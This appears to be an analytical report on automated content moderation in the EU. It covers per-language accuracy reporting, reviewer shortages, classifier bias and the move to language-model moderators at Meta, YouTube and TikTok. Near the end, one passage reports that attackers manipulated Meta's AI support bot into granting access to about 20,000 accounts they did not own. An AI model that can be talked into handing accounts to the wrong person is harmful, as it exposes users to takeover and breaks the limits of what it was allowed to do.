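EU rules require the largest platforms to break down accuracy, precision and recall by the EU's 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that in the reports for the second half of 2025, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven and LinkedIn covered 22, although the study elsewhere describes LinkedIn's figures as being by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

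Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts. Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. Belgium has three official languages, and a figure for Germany mixes German posts with Turkish and Arabic ones. Even a report that follows the template has no row for Turkish, Arabic, Catalan or Romani, because none of them is an official EU language.

According to the EU's instructions, as quoted by the moderation company Checkstep, a post in several languages is counted under the language of the part that breaks the rule. A German video with English subtitles counts as English if the violation is in the subtitles, and counts in both languages if the speech and subtitles break the rule equally. If only the pictures break the rule, the post counts in neither language, so the figures for individual languages leave out some posts that count towards the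 overall figure.

Overall recall is almost no guide to how well the software works in a small language. Facebook reported an overall recall of 52%. If one violation in a thousand were in Maltese and the software missed all of them, but caught 52% of violations in the other languages, overall recall would still be 51.9%.

Separate figures for a small language have large margins of error. If 0.1% of posts break a rule, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains about ten violations. If the software caught five of them, its estimated recall is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81%.

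Differences in precision can also mislead, because equally good software will have lower precision in a language where violations are rarer.

### Removals that Facebook reversed

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, uses an older indicator that Meta calls the automation overturn rate. This is the number of posts Meta restored after software acted on them, divided by all automated actions. It is much lower than the overturn rates in earlier sections, which count only decisions that somebody challenged.

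| Language | Restored | Language | Restored | Language | Restored |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| Maltese | 24.7% | French | 15.7% | Greek | 9.1% |
| Italian | 23.1% | Hungarian | 14.3% | Lithuanian | 8.0% |
| Spanish | 20.6% | Finnish | 13.3% | Bulgarian | 6.9% |
| Dutch | 20.3% | English | 10.7% | Croatian | 6.8% |
| German | 18.5% | Latvian | 10.2% | Estonian | 6.4% |
| Czech | 16.6% | Slovak | 9.8% | Irish | 6.3% |
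| Portuguese | 16.5% | Polish | 9.7% | Romanian | 6.0% |
| Danish | 16.2% | Swedish | 9.7% | Slovenian | 5.9% |

Meta reverses 4.1% of automated decisions across Facebook and Instagram combined, which is lower than any of the 24 rates for individual languages on Facebook. The combined rate therefore can't be an average of those rates alone. It must also cover a great deal of other material, presumably with no identifiable language, so it understates how often Facebook reverses automated decisions on written posts.

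Apart from Maltese, the small languages have surprisingly low error rates. The six languages with the most reviewers (Spanish, Portuguese, German, French, Italian and English) average 17.5%. Of the six with the fewest reviewers, the five other than Maltese average 7.4%.

It would be rash to conclude that the software is more accurate in Slovenian than in German. Meta restores a post only if somebody notices the mistake, usually after the user complains. Leaving aside restorations that don't correct an error:

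Share restored = share wrongly removed × share of wrong removals that Meta corrects

Suppose 20% of automated removals are wrong in each of two languages. If Meta corrects 60% of the mistakes in one and 30% in the other, it will restore 12% and 6% of the removals. If restorations are used to measure errors, the language with the worse appeals process will appear to have half the error rate of the other.

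Other explanations are more favourable to Meta. Its software may act only on the clearest cases in small languages, which would raise precision and lower recall. The mix of violations also affects how accurate moderation appears. Restorations after complaints amounted to 7.6% of Facebook's removals for adult nudity in the EU but 1.0% of those for spam, so moderation will seem more accurate in a language with a lot of spam.

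The Maltese figure may be partly due to chance. Meta gives no counts by language, but if software had acted on only 200 Maltese posts, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. Some of the posts may also have been in other languages. If a platform has a million English posts and 1,000 Maltese ones, and its language detector mistakes 0.1% of the English posts for Maltese, about half the posts it labels as Maltese will be English.

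It is also odd that Meta restored 6.3% of the posts counted as Irish, since it listed no Irish-language reviewers. Either software reversed the decisions, people not listed as knowing Irish reversed them, or many of the posts weren't in Irish.

Meta calls the measure "directionally approximate", since some restorations don't correct errors and many errors are never reversed. The measure is most useful when it is high. Meta restored more than a fifth of the Italian and Spanish posts that its software had acted on, a rate that any defence of the software would have to explain.

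### Abuse that stays up

Targets of abuse depend on Facebook's decisions about other people's posts, and complaints about those decisions succeed less often than complaints from users whose own posts were removed. In the first half of 2025, EU users made 2.25 million complaints about the removal of their own posts, and Facebook restored 786,034 posts, or 35 for every 100 complaints. People who had reported someone else's post made 1.94 million complaints, and Facebook removed 190,252 posts, or 10 for every 100 complaints.

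Many people report posts that merely annoy them, and these complaints cover every rule, not just the one against hate speech, so the gap doesn't prove that Facebook treats reporters unfairly. But according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*, an outside reviewer, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned 61% of the decisions it reviewed in which Facebook had left reported hate speech up, and 74% of Instagram's. The posts targeted groups including migrants, Roma, religious minorities and LGBTQI+ people.

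Most of those cases came from organisations that search for hate speech, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary reports. The cases show that abuse against these groups stays up after people report it. But the article gives no separate rate for each group, so readers can't tell whether Roma, for example, fare worse than migrants.

Mistaken action against harmless posts may be easier to find among demotions than removals. Facebook removed 923,388 posts in the EU for hateful conduct and restored 12 for every 100 complaints. It demoted another 48,115 for the same reason, all but 26 of them by software, and lifted 46 demotions for every 100 complaints. Meta notes that a demoted post has not necessarily broken a rule. Reclaimed slurs, rough jokes between friends and unfamiliar dialect would probably get middling scores from the software, and so be demoted rather than removed. Meta doesn't publish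 whose posts were demoted, so this is a guess.

### Why some languages get worse moderation

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, connect automated moderation's weakness in low-resource languages, which have little digital text, to their absence from the training data. They also analysed 439 million statements of reasons for moderation decisions, filed by eight platforms between September 2023 and January 2024. The platforms applied 99% of these decisions uniformly across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. Automated decisions were faster than manual ones and less often limited to certain countries.

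Moderation software may be more accurate in some places than in others, even when its decisions apply everywhere. If it misclassifies a Slovenian joke as a violation, the joke usually disappears in Portugal as well as in Slovenia. Researchers can't use the database to measure such errors by language because platforms don't have to record a post's language.

A shortage of reviewers in a language worsens the shortage of training data, because Meta's software learns from reviewers' decisions. If each reviewer labeled 500 posts a day, Meta's 635 German speakers would produce about 317,500 labels daily and its three Estonian speakers would produce 1,500. Those 1,500 labels would be divided among a dozen rules, leaving very few Estonian examples of any rare violation.

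Meta builds some of its automation for particular languages and some to work regardless of language. Automation that works across languages can apply patterns learned from German posts to Estonian ones, but the patterns it learned from German insults may not fit Estonian.

A weak classifier also increases the need for reviewers, which is partly why Tonneau and colleagues estimated that Arabic tweets would need at least ten times as many as German tweets. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, so being widely spoken evidently doesn't guarantee that a language is moderated well.

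A platform may not notice when its software fails in a small language. Meta's engineers may investigate if a system's appeals or reversals look abnormal. Suppose a system removes 100,000 posts a day, 100 of them in one small language. If a fault raises the share restored in that language from 10% to 50%, the share restored across all languages rises by only 0.04 percentage points. The engineers would have to monitor each language separately to notice the fault.

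Some systems translate a post and then score the translation. This lets a platform use an English classifier on any language, but the translation can turn an affectionate insult into a plain one or lose the second meaning of a coded word. The system must also identify the language correctly. Checkstep gives the example of "Schmuck", which means jewellery in German and is an insult in Yiddish. A one-word post contains almost no evidence of its language, and detectors often confuse closely related languages even in longer texts.

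Moderation software makes more errors on dialects and mixed languages because it was trained on fewer examples of them. Around 2019, researchers found that hate-speech classifiers scored tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets, partly because annotators had marked ordinary expressions in the dialect as offensive. Later classifiers make more use of the surrounding words, which helps when a single word causes the error. But if the training labels mark the whole sentence as offensive, a better classifier will learn that mistake more thoroughly.

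### Identity words and outside annotators

A classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as evidence of hate because the name often appears in abuse against the group. Suppose the name occurs in 5% of the hateful posts in the training data and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The odds that a post is hateful are then ten times higher when the name is present. A post that would score 0.10 without the name would score about 0.53 with it.

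This may improve the classifier's overall results on the test set. But members of the group use the word to describe themselves far more often than other people do, so most of the resulting false positives fall on them. The shortcut doesn't raise the score of abuse that avoids the word, so it can produce both errors in the two-group example. Adding harmless posts that contain the word to the training data weakens the shortcut, if the annotators recognize those posts as harmless.

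Annotators from outside a community often don't recognize when its members use a slur as a greeting. Suppose only 20% of a platform's annotators know about this use, and the platform takes the majority label of three annotators chosen at random. The majority will understand the greeting only about 10% of the time, and with nine annotators, only about 2% of the time. Adding annotators makes the result worse here because most of them lack the same knowledge.

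A platform could instead ask annotators who know the community to label such posts, though community members disagree about who may use a slur and when. Even when these annotators disagree, their labels are more informative than unanimous labels from people who don't understand the word.

The same gap can affect how a removed post is reviewed. Meta's tool for highlighting slurs depends on the region where the content is reviewed, which may not be the region the writer comes from. If the reviewer also takes the greeting for abuse, the appeal fails and the mistake isn't counted in the share of removed posts that are restored. Facebook restores a low share of the posts it removes for hateful conduct, which could be because the removals were careful or because reviewers misread the same posts that the software did.

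### Languages without enough reviewers

Euronews (2024) reported that in 2024 TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Its eight Croatian-language moderators also handled Serbian posts. TikTok claimed to cover at least one official language of every EU country. This can be true because English is also an official language in Malta and Ireland, but an English-speaking moderator is little help to someone abused in Maltese.

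Human reviewers at Meta process every notice of illegal content that users submit under the Digital Services Act. When several people send notices about the same post, Meta applies the first manual decision to the duplicates. This avoids contradictory answers, but if the first reviewer relied on a poor translation, later notices from fluent speakers may not lead to another review.

### What language-model moderators change

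Language-model moderators work from a written policy, so a platform can apply a rule to Estonian posts without first collecting thousands of Estonian violations. They can also read the original post without translation. There is little evidence that they perform equally well across languages. The older models in Zefr's comparison did worse outside English, and OpenAI's later tests used exam questions rather than slang and insults.

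The models probably also depend less on identity words. In the Twitch audit, they caught far more hateful messages than AutoMod, which relied heavily on slurs. This is good evidence that they miss less abuse, but only a test on the targeted groups' own conversations could show whether they also remove fewer permitted posts by members of those groups.

Posts that mix languages remain a problem because a model may judge a post differently when part of it is in another language. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* presents a method to address this. Sending such posts to a person helps only if the platform employs someone who reads both languages.

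The shortage of qualified people also limits how well a platform can check a model. To measure precision in Maltese as closely as in the first section's example, Meta's one Maltese reviewer would have to label about 530 flagged posts, which is roughly a day's work. Measuring recall with a simple random sample would take the same person about 1,900 working days. The smaller sample of 55,000 unflagged posts in the last section's audit would take 110 working days.

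## What happened when platforms relied more on automation

YouTube, Meta and TikTok have all shifted moderation work from people to software since 2020, though Meta cut back its automatic enforcement for a time in 2025. None of the companies published results for a comparison group that kept the old system, and other things changed at the same time, such as the rules, the news or the way a company measured its results.

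### YouTube sends its reviewers home

YouTube's software normally flags suspect videos, and human reviewers decide whether the videos break the rules. In 2020 the pandemic kept most of those reviewers at home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or it could let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed. It chose the second option and accepted that it would make more mistakes, especially on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The additional videos removed included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

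In April to June 2020, the first full quarter under this system, YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos, up from 8,988,500 in the same quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). YouTube says this was more than double the previous quarter's total, while The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) says it was nearly double. Appeals changed more than removals. The first two rows below come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*, and the other rows are derived from them.

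| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals without reinstatement | 125,000 | 164,000 |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% |

YouTube's software almost certainly made more mistakes per removal than the software and reviewers had made together. Reinstatements nearly quadrupled, but they would have only roughly doubled, to about 82,000, if mistakes had grown in line with removals. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes (penalties against the account) for most videos that it removed without human review, which gave users less reason to appeal. That may be why unsuccessful appeals rose by only a third. It can't explain the rise in successful appeals, because users whose videos were wrongly removed also had less reason to appeal.

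It is unclear how many more videos were wrongly removed. The 161,000 reinstated videos are only 1.4% of removals, but fewer than 3% of removals were appealed. YouTube says its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by software each quarter. With far fewer reviewers, some videos they would have cleared were presumably removed. If 2 million were, about 82% of removals were correct, and YouTube reinstated only one in twelve of the wrongly removed videos.

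The benefit is even harder to measure. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views, so the software often acted early. But neither account gives this figure for an earlier quarter, and YouTube did not estimate how many harmful videos people watched. People stuck at home may also have uploaded different kinds of videos.

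### Meta switches some of its software off

In January 2025 Meta decided to focus its proactive searches on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. It would rely more on users' reports for less severe violations, although it continued to hide bullying and some other content from teenagers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists the technical changes. The company turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required more than one review before removing content. These changes should raise precision and lower recall.

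Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large-scale adversarial spam. It reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) noted that Meta didn't explain how it had calculated this. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

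The reductions appear to be in the number of mistakes, which also falls when a platform removes less. Facebook was removing much less content. Its spam removals dropped from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, and it acted on 3.4 million hateful posts, the fewest since 2018. The number of posts Meta restored after users appealed also fell, which would happen if Meta were either more careful or less active.

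Meta's first worldwide precision figures, for the third quarter of 2025, imply that about one removal in ten was still wrong. That is at best a moderate improvement on the earlier estimate of one or two in ten, and the two estimates may not cover the same removals. If the American error rate fell from 15% to 10%, removals would have had to fall by 62.5% for the number of mistakes to fall by 75%. Most of the reduction in mistakes would then have come from removing less content.

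Removing less is a real gain for people who would otherwise have lost permitted posts. Whether it was worth it depends on what else stayed up. Meta reported that prevalence hardly changed for most kinds of violation. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook moved much more:

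| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---:|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | rose again | The effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for reviewers, which changed how they labelled samples |
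| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in eighteen months. Meta says narrower enforcement caused part of the rise, and the drop after it adjusted its detection software supports this. But the new labelling explains an unknown share of the biggest jump. Meta could measure that share by having reviewers with the new training relabel the samples from 2024.

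The comparison is less reliable for hate speech, because Meta changed its rules at the same time to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously banned. Those posts no longer count towards prevalence. The digital-rights group SMEX (2025) concluded that Meta's stable figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms, which is a fair conclusion for hate speech.

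The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before the change to 78,000 in the six months after, according to ASIS International. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the study covered 100 members from both parties and that violent threats quadrupled.

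These results are compatible with Meta's prevalence figures, because even a tripling of abuse against 100 politicians would be too small to show up in them. The results also don't show that moderation alone caused the rise. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* notes that the researchers also blamed greater exposure to political content. Politicians whose posts reach more people get more comments of every kind, so the abusive share of comments in each period would be a better measure than the count. That share could also have changed because a new administration took office that same January.

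### Meta moves review to language models

By early 2025 Meta was already using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. This can't cause a wrongful removal, but it can let a violation through. On 19 March 2026 Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that over the next few years more advanced AI systems would take over enforcement wherever they consistently did better than its current methods. People would still write the rules, evaluate the systems and make the most consequential decisions. Meta also said it would rely less on outside contractors, one of which is Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

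Meta published several early test results. One system found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. A system that detects fraudulent shop sites reduced views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by 7%.

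Only the first result directly compares software with reviewers on both kinds of error. The 5,000 scam attempts are hard to interpret without knowing how many others got through. The last result is the smallest, but it comes closest to measuring what users gained because it counts what they saw.

By June Meta had a broader claim, that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Meta has not published the numbers behind it. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the result might look like this for a set of posts that includes 10,000 violations:

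| | People | Language model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations found | 8,000 | 8,800 |
| Permitted posts wrongly removed | 1,000 | 870 |
| Precision | 89% | 91% |
| Recall | 80% | 88% |

That would be a useful improvement on both counts. If the model and the reviewers judged the same posts, the reviewers must have missed at least one violation in eleven for the model to find 10% more. The professional reviewers in Zefr's comparison caught 97% of violations, which left too few for any model to find 10% more. Meta's reviewers may have had harder posts or less time.

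Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. This is a better standard than the labels of ordinary frontline staff. But the 13% is an average, which can hide worse results in some categories. If ten categories were equally error-prone, a model that made 20% fewer mistakes in nine and 50% more in the tenth would also average 13% fewer. The independent tests described earlier found large differences between models, so it matters which one Meta tested. Meta had been using Google's Gemini but told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times report from June. In November Meta was still giving the same two percentages and attributing them to its "latest tests".

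### How much Meta has replaced, and when

The Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta planned to raise this share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder reports that the models reached the 50% mark in 2025, while heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) say only that they had reached it by June 2026.

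Meta's public statements fit the later date better. In December 2025 Meta was still describing tests and a transition that would take several years, and in November 2026 it said it had begun experimenting with the more advanced systems "earlier this year". The earlier date is possible if the count includes posts that models simply cleared from the queues.

Some news reports also present the share of review requests that AI will handle as the share of reviewers it will replace. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* reports that Meta will replace more than 90% of its review employees for certain types of content. But the requests left for people are likely to be the hard ones. If people used to spend 30 seconds on each request and now spend two minutes on each of the remaining 10%, their total review time falls by only 60%.

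Even so, staff numbers are falling. Meta reported about 23% fewer moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026 than in its previous report. Contractors lose their work first, when Meta doesn't renew its contracts with the companies that employ them. The Financial Times reports that the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that cost is the reason.

### What employees and users report

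Some employees told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta was moving too fast, with too little oversight and too few measures of performance. Meta rejects these claims. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarizes harsher accounts that the Guardian published on 25 November. Employees said the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Even users who know somebody at Meta now find it much harder to get a mistake corrected.

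Anonymous testimony can't establish an error rate, and employees who handle complaints mostly see the cases that went wrong. Such testimony is much better evidence of team size and of whether anyone answers when a case needs attention.

Meta's published averages show that the share of removals that were wrong fell from about 13% to 8% on Instagram between the third quarter of 2025 and the end of June 2026, and hardly changed on Facebook. These figures are the best published evidence for Meta's position, but they end five months before the Guardian's story and combine all languages and rules. Mistakes could have become more common in Amharic or in political satire while the average improved.

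Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook by closing gaps in enforcement. Prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. However, Meta had announced in March that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so the measurement may have changed at the same time as enforcement.

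Using similar models to enforce the rules and to measure prevalence could make prevalence look lower than it is. Suppose the enforcement model fails to recognize a certain kind of nude image, so those images stay up. If the model that labels the prevalence sample has the same weakness, it will label them as permitted, and they won't be counted as violations. Meta could check for this by having people label part of the same sample and publishing both sets of results.

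### Appeals and account bans

Mistakes matter more when people lose their accounts. Meta promised in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. Both can be true if software handles the early stages of an appeal and many users never reach a person. Meta gives no separate precision figure for disabled accounts, so its overall figures don't show how often accounts are disabled by mistake.

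Meta's AI support assistant, which answers questions at any hour and can help users follow an appeal, was supposed to make redress easier. Meta says it typically responds within five seconds and that most people who gave feedback reported a good experience. But attackers got its AI support bot to give them access to accounts they did not own before Meta fixed the fault. Social Media Today reports that about 20,000 Instagram accounts were affected. A support system that can restore accounts can also give them to the wrong person, so Meta has to balance quick help against careful identity checks.

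### TikTok's smaller teams

TikTok's reported number of moderators for the EU fell by 41% between October 2024 and the first half of 2026, though a change in how moderators are counted could explain part of the drop.

Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* gives worldwide figures for a period between those two dates. TikTok removed about 204.5 million videos in three months, or 0.7% of uploads, and automated systems detected and took down 186.6 million of them. TikTok later reinstated 8.95 million videos (4.4% of removals). It took down 94.8% of the flagged content within 24 hours of posting.

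If most of the reinstatements corrected real errors, at least several million removals were probably wrong. But data from one quarter can't show whether the error rate rose as the staff shrank, and the staff numbers cover only the EU while the removals are worldwide. TikTok's declared accuracy fell during 2025, but TikTok may have changed how it measured accuracy. The effect of the staff cuts on TikTok's moderation is therefore unknown.

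### The dispute over replacing reviewers

Meta argues that AI should do the moderation work it does better than people, and that people should do the rest. It says AI can keep up with scammers and drug sellers who constantly change tactics, spare people from repetitive reviews of graphic material, and take on more work in any language when needed. According to Meta, its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. Meta also says the systems apply its rules more consistently and can quickly learn new slang and coded meanings.

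Critics mainly object that platforms lose local knowledge when they lose the people who have it. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) argues that this does the most harm to communities in politically unstable places, where online abuse has led to offline persecution before. APC, an international network of digital-rights groups, describes the old arrangement as chronically understaffed and slow to respond to appeals, with underpaid, traumatized workers, and fears that Meta will weaken it further. It points to X, where the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that slurs against gay men rose by 58% and slurs against transgender people by 62% after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and cut much of its safety staff. X also reinstated banned accounts in that period, so the staff cuts are only one possible cause.

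Critics also worry about redress. York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued a month into the pandemic that platforms' new automated processes should be highly transparent, temporary and easy to appeal. YouTube came close to meeting the last condition in 2020, when it put extra staff on appeals and withheld most strikes. Meta's employees, by contrast, describe more automation and fewer people to correct it.

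The companies' argument about consistency and the critics' argument about the spread of mistakes both concern having one system make nearly all the decisions. EMARKETER warns that AI can make mistakes faster and in greater numbers than people. Suppose 1,000 reviewers share the posts in a language equally. If one of them mistakes a friendly greeting for abuse, about one greeting in a thousand comes down. If a language model reviews all the posts and makes the same mistake, most of the greetings come down. Once engineers notice the mistake, they can correct the model for everybody, which is faster than retraining reviewers. For example, the bug that more than doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025 affected many posts, but Meta says it lasted only a very brief time.

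### Data that would settle it

A platform that introduces a language model in stages can easily compare it with human reviewers. It could randomly assign posts from the same queue to reviewers or to the model, then have experts judge a sample of each group's decisions without knowing who made them. If reviewers were wrong about 10% of posts and the model about 8.7%, which is 13% fewer errors, roughly 7,900 labelled decisions from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. This is a small sample, since Meta's reviewers were handling over 2 million items a day a few years ago. Testing each language separately would take many times more labels, but critics' claims are mostly about particular languages and can't be tested with a single average.

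Some of this evidence may already exist in Meta's EU reports. If the definitions stayed the same, comparing precision and recall by language in the last two reports would show whether moderation in the small languages got better or worse as the language models took over. Nothing similar exists for Amharic, Bengali or Urdu, so the comparison would not address APC's concerns, which are about South Asia.

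The claims about redress can't be tested unless Meta publishes what share of appeals a person examined and how long users waited for that review. Meta could also have people re-examine a random sample of the appeals that software rejected. If they upheld nearly all of those rejections, quick automated appeals would look like an improvement. The most useful figures on the spread of mistakes would be how many posts each major fault affected and how many hours passed before somebody noticed it.

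The claim that automation protects reviewers also needs supporting figures. Meta could publish how many hours a week each remaining reviewer spent on graphic material before and after the change.
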